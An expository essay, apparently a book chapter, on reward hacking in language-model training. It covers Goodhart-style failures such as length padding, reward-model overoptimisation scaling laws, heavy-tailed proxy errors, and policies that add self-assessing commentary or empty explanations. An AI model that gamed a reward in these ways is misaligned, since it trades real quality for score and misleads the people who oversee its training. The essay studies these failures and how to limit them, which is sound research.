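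Training on word count is mostly an example of the *adversarial* form, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. An incentive makes an agent pursue a measure, and the agent raises it through a cause that the designer had ignored. When the measure is word count, that cause is padding. The term "cobra effect" comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. "Adversarial" is slightly misleading, since a policy can learn to pad without any hostile aim if updates reinforce whatever scores well.

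These forms of failure also occur together. The *LongWriter-Zero* reward model gave higher scores to drafts with terms such as "quantum entanglement". This would have distorted even a simple choice among drafts, and training made the distortion worse.

### Defining a proxy and a hackable proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that when the policy may be any probability distribution over actions, almost no pair of reward functions meets this standard. A pair qualifies only if one function is constant or both rank all policies identically. A proxy made by leaving terms out of the true reward is usually hackable too. Word count fails the test because padding raises length $L$ and lowers quality $Q$.

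Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this standard too restrictive to be useful and judge a proxy by the behaviour its designer had in mind. They start from a *base policy* $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which for a language model is usually the model before reinforcement learning. A reward is an *$r$-correlated proxy* if it has correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, so the two rewards may differ by any amount on documents that the base policy never writes.

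Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average true reward of policy $\pi$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

and the proxy is *hackable* if a policy that maximises it has this property. In the example, word count is a 0.32-correlated proxy. It's also hackable if the writer's options are the documents within its effort budget, because the longest of these has a quality of −1 and the average original draft has 0. The threshold makes the definition narrower than common usage. A policy that doubled its word count and left quality exactly where it was would not be hacking the reward in this sense.

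The definition fits the five cases in which Laidlaw and colleagues tested it. In a traffic simulator, the true goal was a short total commute and the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The trained policy made its cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved fast while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. In a test with language models, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy had a median true reward of 16.37, and unrestrained training on the proxy lowered it to 9.16. The larger model is also a proxy for what people want, and Laidlaw and colleagues say that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

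They also prove how much improvement a correlation can guarantee. Applied to length and quality, their bound is

$$\frac{\Delta Q}{\sigma_Q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma_L} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in a policy's average relative to the base policy and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new distribution of documents has moved from the old one, and it grows very fast when the policy writes documents that the base policy hardly ever would. The theorem requires that the trained policy write only documents to which the base policy gives some positive probability.

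With $r = 0.32$ the guarantee is weak. If average content and average padding rise equally and their spread stays the same, the right-hand side is positive only until the average length has risen by about 0.45 standard deviations. Choosing the longest of 16 drafts raises it by 1.77 standard deviations. If the policy adds four units of padding per unit of content, the right-hand side is negative from the first step, and quality does fall from that step. By the time the drafts average $C = 1$ and $F = 4$, $\chi^2$ is about 24 million, and the bound rules out almost nothing. A correlation therefore supports only small changes from the original drafts, and only in some directions.

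### Qualities that the reward leaves out

Word count fails as a reward because it encourages something harmful, but many rewards fail because they leave out something valuable. The reward for *LongWriter-Zero*, for example, omitted factual accuracy. Economists studied this kind of omission in wages long before language models existed.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills on the test. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at a private cost, and the employer benefits from all the tasks but can tie pay only to those it can measure. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 and not task 2. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best rate of pay for task 1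 is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. $C_{22}$ is the rate at which task 2 gets harder as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is the rate at which work on task 1 makes task 2 harder. For each extra unit of task 1, the worker cuts task 2 by $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units, so the second term is the damage to the unmeasured task. If the damage is large enough, the best rate is negative even though the employer values task 1.

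Suppose a customer can measure whether a home contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works. Suppose also that careless work is worthless, and that the contractor finds an hour spent on care as hard as an hour spent on speed. Any bonus for punctuality would make the contractor put all the effort into speed, so a fixed wage is best. This result assumes that people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Similarly, a language model already writes tolerable documents before reinforcement learning, so leaving a measure out of the reward can be better than including it.

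Magazines pay some writers by the word. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their theory can help explain why a freelancer might be paid this way while a staff reporter gets a fixed wage. In their model, independent contractors can be given stronger incentives because they own assets that lose value if neglected. A freelancer's asset is presumably a reputation, which padding would damage. A policy in training has no such asset, and only qualities that affect the reward can affect its update.

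*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker with a system that has no preferences beyond its reward. People value $L$ attributes of the world and always want more of each, but the reward depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Resources are limited, so more of any attribute leaves less for the others, and each attribute has a minimum. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on a rewarded one and get a higher reward, so the state wouldn't be final.

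Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the reward counts only ad revenue and engagement. If the minimum for each attribute is 0 and the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, utility starts at 18. Maximising the reward moves the rewarded attributes to about 7.1 each and the omitted ones to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. An even split, with 5 of each, would give 20. Utility needn't fall at once. In their own run it rose at first, because the system could improve the rewarded attributes before it had to take much from the others.

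A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the limit on resources must prevent unlimited gains in other attributes from offsetting that fall. This is less alarming for most documents, since a market report, for example, can't be less accurate than completely false. The theorem fits better if quality includes harm to readers who act on the report. Both theorems concern a system that maximizes its reward, and a training run may stop long before that point.

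### Is under-investment inevitable?

A recent paper claims a more general result. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that any optimised AI system will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. A document has $N$ qualities, and the evaluation covers $K$ of them, with $K < N$. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, each of which improves with its own effort at a diminishing rate. If $w_i$ is the true value of quality $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the reward, the system behaves as if the quality were worth

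$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward drives behaviour rather than values the system has already absorbed. Uncovered qualities have the lowest ratio of $\tilde w_i$ to $w_i$, so they get less effort than they would if the system maximised true quality.

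Suppose a report has two equally valuable qualities, readability and accuracy, and the reward covers only readability. Let both true values and the reward weight be 1, let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The effective weights are then 1 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy. Effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights, so readability gets 80% and accuracy 20%, though an even split would be best. Total quality is only about 5% below its maximum, so the loss that the proof establishes can be small.

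This also doesn't mean that accuracy gets worse during training, because the comparison is with the best possible split of effort, not with the starting model. If the starting model split one unit of useful effort evenly, accuracy would get 0.5 units. If training then tripled the useful effort in each report but gave accuracy only 20% of it, accuracy would get 0.6 units, so it would still improve, though by less than it could have.

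The main proof holds under its assumptions, but a corollary about predicting the distortion is too strong. Wang and Huang define a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, and state that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. But if the reward weight for readability in the example drops to 0.8, its index is 0.9, and readability still gets 76% of the effort instead of 50%. This happens because accuracy's index is lower still, at 0.5, and whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the others.

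Wang and Huang say that nobody working on alignment should be able to deny their axioms, but the axiom of finite evaluation is easier to deny than they suggest. They count a reward model that produces a single score as covering one dimension, since one number can't record $N$ separate qualities. But it doesn't have to, because a single score equal to the true weighted sum of all the qualities would lead to the best split of effort in their own model. The theorem applies when the score gives at least one quality no weight, which is probably true of most rewards for documents but doesn't follow from the score being one number.

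### When the same effort produces both

All three models assume in their main results that measured and unmeasured qualities compete for effort, but sometimes they don't. For example, if a reward checks whether each quotation in a report appears in the cited source, the policy has to find the relevant passages to pass reliably. This also makes the surrounding claims more likely to be right. A reward that only counted citations would not have this benefit, because a policy can add citations without consulting any sources.

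When work on the measured task also makes the unmeasured one easier, $C_{12}$ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is negative, and the best reward for the measured task goes up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof fails in this case at its only step, because lowering the omitted quality frees no resources for anything else. Wang and Huang's proof excludes shared effort by assuming that each quality depends only on its own effort. They accept that shared effort would reduce the distortion, and say without proof that some would remain wherever the overlap is incomplete.

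A crude proxy can still work if competition for effort is mild enough. In the content-and-padding example, a length reward improves quality as long as adding content takes less than twice as much effort as adding padding. A filter that made it harder to add padding undetected could therefore make a harmful length reward useful without changing the correlation. The repetition penalty in *LongWriter-Zero* made it harder to pad with plain copying, but not with most paraphrase.

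## How does the loss of quality grow with more optimisation?

In a typical experiment that rewards an imperfect proxy, the proxy and the target rise together at first. Then the target peaks and declines while the proxy keeps rising, so a designer who tracks only the proxy sees steady progress. The example of content and padding follows this path if early updates add both equally and later ones add mostly padding.

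Not every proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible shapes, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every document does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

### KL divergence as the horizontal axis

To draw such a curve, researchers need a scale for the amount of optimisation. Training steps don't work well because they vary in size, and best-of-n, which draws $n$ drafts from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score, has no steps at all. The usual choice is the KL divergence of the optimised policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$,

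$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible documents $y$ and the unit is the nat. If a policy stopped writing half of its usual documents and wrote each of the others twice as often, it would be $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from where it started. For best-of-n, researchers use the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 drafts and 5.9 for the best of 1,000, whatever the reward.

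KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of a change. In the content-and-padding example, suppose the spread of the drafts stays the same. Raising average content by 1 unit and average padding by 4 then moves the policy 8.5 nats and lowers quality by 1. Raising average content alone by about 4.1 units moves the policy just as far but raises quality by about 4.1.

### The measurements of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes with more optimisation, using GPT-3 models at OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare pairs of answers to instructions, and used the results to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with both best-of-n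 and PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO, and scored the answers with the gold model.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the gain erodes. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n formula on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

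Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The whole gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

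and the gain is gone at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance of the peak.

These results suggest that best-of-n is fairly hard to overdo. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 drafts, and the whole gain is lost at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. Reinforcement learning is easier to overdo. Gao and colleagues observed that KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both approximations hold, a run loses its whole gain by 2.7 times the number of steps it took to reach the peak.

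Raising or lowering the gold score also took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Regressional failure alone can't explain the decline, because independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy only makes the target rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that this holds at any length. In other experiments, they saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

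### What moves the peak

In reinforcement learning, larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. With $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and move the peak from about 7 nats to about 20. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more optimisation before quality starts to fall.

More comparisons also helped, although the relationship was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A single pass over four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but four passes over the same data did not change it.

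A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, which had the same effect as stopping early. The team cautions that this finding may depend on the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares using a weaker penalty with repeatedly resetting the reference model to the current policy, which is equivalent in theory. In experiments the two reached similar proxy rewards, but the resets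 gave a significantly higher true reward, so the path that training takes evidently affects the true reward too.

### How well the formulas have held up

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that the policies had shortcuts besides length.

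The role of data became clearer with Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation only adds risk. Data also helps very slowly. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

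Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak score. With noisy labels the fit was slightly worse, and for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fit about as well. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing drafts that imitates reinforcement learning. They did not train any policies or collect human ratings.

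The curve is therefore well established for gold models, but its exact shape for human readers isn't. A gold model may share some of the proxies' faults, in which case the experiments would understate the damage. The experiments also used answers to general instructions, which are much shorter than most reports or stories.

### Is any proxy safe at every level of optimisation?

A designer might avoid the peak by using an unhackable proxy, which Skalse and colleagues define as one where a higher expected score never means a lower expected true reward. One of their examples shows why such a proxy is hard to find. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must follow a fixed plan, this proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the owner's reward.

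The guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten. Its average proxy reward is 0.9 and the owner's average reward is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning the attic every time and never the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the owner's reward falls to 1.

A language model always acts at random in this sense, and training can slightly shift the probability of any document. The expected reward changes in proportion to such shifts, so each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the proxy and the target share that direction, some small shift will raise the proxy and lower the target. This is true even among policies that already score well on the proxy, because small shifts are still possible among them.

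Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of an unhackable proxy is arguably too strict, because a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. They also prove that any finite set of policies with some variety in behaviour has at least one nontrivial unhackable proxy, but a language model's possible policies are not a finite set, since its probabilities can vary continuously. They conclude that in practice designers have to limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

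### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) replaces this yes-or-no standard with an angle. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states by choosing actions. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Together these points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in the same space.

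Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between proxy and target is less than 90 degrees, the target rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, perhaps because some action's probability can't go below zero, and can then move only along that face. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, and the target may now fall. Each new face changes the direction again and could make the target fall.

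If the designer knows that the angle is at most $\theta$, this picture yields a stopping rule. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, m$$

Here $J_1$ is the expected proxy reward, $\eta_i$ is the point for policy $\pi_i$, and $m$ is the steepest possible gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. For $\theta = 30°$, training stops when the gain falls below half of $m$. If the policy reaches a face along which the proxy rises at only 20 degrees, the gain is $\sin 20° \approx 0.34$ of the maximum, and in the worst case the target changes by $\sin(20° - 30°) \approx -0.17$ per unit of distance. If the proxy rose at 40 degrees, the target would rise even in the worst case.

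In 30,400 simulations of small grids, trees and random environments, the target rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any target within the angle might fall, even though the actual target may still be rising.

The guarantee holds only if the designer doesn't underestimate the angle $\theta$. If the true angle is larger than assumed, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. The rule also assumes that the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks during training. If it doesn't, the rule may only stop at a worse point than necessary. For documents, $\eta$ is the greater obstacle, because every partial text is a separate state and the designer could only estimate $\eta$ from samples. Estimating $\theta$ would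 take expert ratings.

A weak proxy allows almost no optimisation before training has to stop. If we apply the geometry loosely to content and padding, the angle between word count and quality is about 72 degrees. The sine of that angle is 0.95, so training would have to stop once the gain fell 5% below its maximum.

For best-of-n, *Whether or Where?* (2026) chooses $n$ by examining how true quality changes with proxy rank among the highest-scoring drafts. This requires a set of drafts whose true quality is known.

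### Errors with heavy tails

Limiting KL divergence works only if a small change to the policy can't produce a very large proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can when the proxy's error has a *heavy tail*, meaning the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the original policy's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new policy could score above a million on one draft in a thousand and leave the other drafts unchanged. This would raise the average score by about 1,000 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats. By producing higher scores less often, the policy could get a larger gain with an even smaller KL divergence.

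Average document quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of the drafts are the same as before. If quality has a light tail, a small enough KL divergence can change its average only slightly. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the documents stay no better than at the start.

With a *light tail*, this trick requires a large KL divergence for the score it gains. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, writing a document that scores above 1,000 in one draft out of a thousand raises the average by about 1 and adds about 1 nat of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the target grow indefinitely.

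This result requires the error to be independent of quality. In one of the paper's examples, the proxy measures very good and very bad documents exactly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality, yet the documents with the highest scores are nearly all mediocre ones whose scores were inflated by large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise shows that how the error depends on the target can matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

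Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though one for random text was ambiguous. They also searched for short texts with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence of light tails, but they couldn't search all possible texts. They suspect that the gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the error depended on the target.

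The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Best-of-n is safer because it can only choose from the documents sampled. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

### What this suggests for length, style and format

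Kwa and colleagues measured only learned reward models, so for the other proxies the kind of error is a matter of inference.

A reward of one point per word probably has the most dangerous error. If a model were equally likely to stop after every word, lengths would have a light tail, but models sometimes get stuck copying text, which makes extreme lengths more common. Suppose that drafts normally have 1,000 words, and one in 10,000 gets stuck and runs to 50,000. Raising the share of stuck drafts to one in 100 adds almost 500 words to the average, yet shifts the policy by a KL divergence of only about 0.04 nats. The tail isn't heavy in the strict sense, because the maximum length limits the gain.

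A length reward capped at 1, as in *LongWriter-Zero*, rules out this trick, because changing 1% of the drafts can raise the average by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards for this reason. Quality can still rise and then fall in the ordinary way, because padding also raises a bounded length reward.

Style scores from a learned reward model probably have light tails, judging by the two models that Kwa and colleagues tested. But those tests used texts of at most 1,024 tokens, and long documents may behave differently. The error in these scores is also unlikely to be independent of quality, since the misplaced technical terms that raised *LongWriter-Zero*'s scores also made its drafts worse. Average log probability, the other measure of fluency, can't exceed zero, so its upper tail can't be heavy.

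A pass-or-fail format check has the most limited error, because its reward is either 0 or 1. If 40% of drafts already pass, the policy can reach a perfect score by writing only those drafts, in the same relative proportions as before. This takes $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$ nats of KL divergence, and the average quality becomes that of the drafts that passed originally. Training can also move the policy further than this. Every passing draft gets the same reward, so the check doesn't prevent the policy from drifting towards a valid but nearly empty template.

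## What happens when longer documents earn more?

Learned reward models often give longer answers higher scores, so the policy learns to write longer answers even when no formula counts words. Earlier researchers noticed that answers grew longer during training but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO, the optimiser they used. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from training came from length.

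The experiments used versions of Llama-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains general questions with paragraph-length answers that people had compared. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then optimised a policy against it using PPO with a KL penalty. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

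### Comparing answers of equal length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward changed within each band. They then averaged these changes, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If training had only replaced short answers with long ones of the kind the model already wrote, the average reward within each band would have stayed the same and the weighted average of the changes would be zero.

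On WebGPT, training raised the reward by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Answers on Stack were already near the maximum length before training, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as those before it, which left little to compare in most length bands. The team repeated the experiment with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens. The reward then rose by only 0.20, and 15% of that gain was independent of length. By this better estimate, length still accounted for most of the gain.

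### Rewarding nothing but length

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of the target length gets 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared 500 answers per dataset with the starting model's answers. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

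| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight drafts from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward came within two points of the learned reward on every dataset. On WebGPT, it produced answers only 18 tokens longer than the starting model's. The learned reward's answers were 112 tokens longer still, but annotators favored them hardly any more.

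Training for length also did better than choosing the longest of eight drafts on WebGPT and RLCD, although the chosen drafts were longer. This is surprising, because in the example of content and padding, training lowered quality and selection raised it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive text is very unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty is large for a policy that pads by repetition and small for one that adds some detail. The runs without a penalty fit this explanation, since they produced longer answers that won less often on the same two datasets. The longest of eight drafts may also be long because it rambles, and selecting by length doesn't penalize rambling.

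The simulated annotators may favour long answers, which limits what these win rates can show. The poor results for the longest drafts suggest that length alone didn't win comparisons, but an answer that merely looks more thorough might. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that when GPT-4 compared models, their win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in their answers. No human readers compared the answers in the length-only experiment. It shows that a learned reward was barely better than a word count at satisfying the simulated annotators, but it doesn't establish that either method helped readers.

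### Why reward models favour length

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer answer in a pair was preferred, and compared this with the accuracy of their reward models. They also measured the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same question.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
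| Accuracy of the standard reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Its correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer in fewer than 56% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length, so length accounts for about half of the variation in scores among answers to the same question.

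To find out how a weak tendency became strong, the team tracked the reward model's confidence on each pair over several passes through the data. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model never learned to tell the better answer from the worse. Its confident predictions followed length closely, and the wrong ones were usually wrong because the longer answer was worse. Length is easy to detect, and the longer answer is better slightly more often than not, so a model that can't detect quality relies on length. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the one with 7 billion.

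One way to balance the training data is to remove pairs of answers until the longer answer wins as often as it loses at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The standard model, trained on the unbalanced data, had apparently learned little from WebGPT besides length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so an unbalanced dataset can't be the whole cause.

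Park and colleagues found a similar amplification in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one dataset of conversations, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens, about 5% more than the 75.7 of the rejected ones. The trained model wrote answers about twice as long as either.

### Self-explanation in Writing-Zero

These answers are a paragraph or two long, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in creative writing, with a stronger model and longer texts. The team trained Qwen3-32B-Base, mostly on Chinese writing requests. The version trained using GRPO with an ordinary reward model produced responses averaging 1,872 in length (the paper doesn't give the unit), of which 417 was commentary on how well the text met the request. The version trained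 with the team's own method averaged 1,292, with 58 of commentary. Commentary made up 22% of the first model's output and 4.5% of the second's, and it accounted for more than 60% of the difference in length.

In the team's method, a language model compares two drafts, writes criteria and a critique, and scores each draft from 0 to 10. It is instructed to lower the relevance score of drafts that contain unnecessary information. One draft from each group serves as a reference, and every draft gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't. The two versions therefore differ in both the reward and the training algorithm, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

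The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human preferences about creative writing more accurately than the other reward model, at 64.7% against 57.5%. But the policy trained on it scored 2.83 on the team's own test, compared with 3.84 for the other policy, and some of its outputs were gibberish. That policy also had the highest WritingBench score in the comparison, at 8.87. Accuracy on existing pairs evidently doesn't predict how a reward model will behave once a policy is optimised against it.

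The evidence from human judges is more limited. Jia and colleagues also took two models that had already had supervised training, trained one with the ordinary reward and the other with the new method, and had people compare them on 166 requests. The new method won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model trained with the new method also still added commentary. When asked for a farewell card for a cat that had lived with its owner for 15 years, the model with the ordinary reward wrote four cards and an analysis of their design, while the other model wrote one poem and then explained its design in five points.

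### When a reward makes explanations shorter

At Meta, the same kind of training made text shorter. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason in writing about whether a piece of content breaks a given policy, then label it. When the reward depended on whether the final label was correct, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and often had almost no content. The reward gave no credit for either the explanation or brevity, and the team used no KL penalty, which might have kept the explanations close to their original form.

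The shorter explanations also distorted a measure of accuracy. The rate of factual errors appeared to fall during training, but mainly because the explanations made fewer factual claims. Liu and colleagues found no real improvement in how well the reasoning was grounded in the policy. A designer who counted errors per document would have mistaken the shorter explanations for progress. Counting errors per claim would at least have allowed for the change in length.

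### Are the longer answers simply better?

A longer answer may contain more information and so deserve a higher reward. Singhal and colleagues accept this possibility, and their comparison of answers within length bands can't rule it out. A policy that adds relevant facts also moves its answers into longer bands, so the analysis would attribute the improvement to length.

In their sample outputs, the longer answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and went through the other options, though with some doubtful physics. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave a single sentence about muscle memory before training. After training it gave a worse answer, a long paragraph that mentioned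 medication and concluded that staying in bed is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

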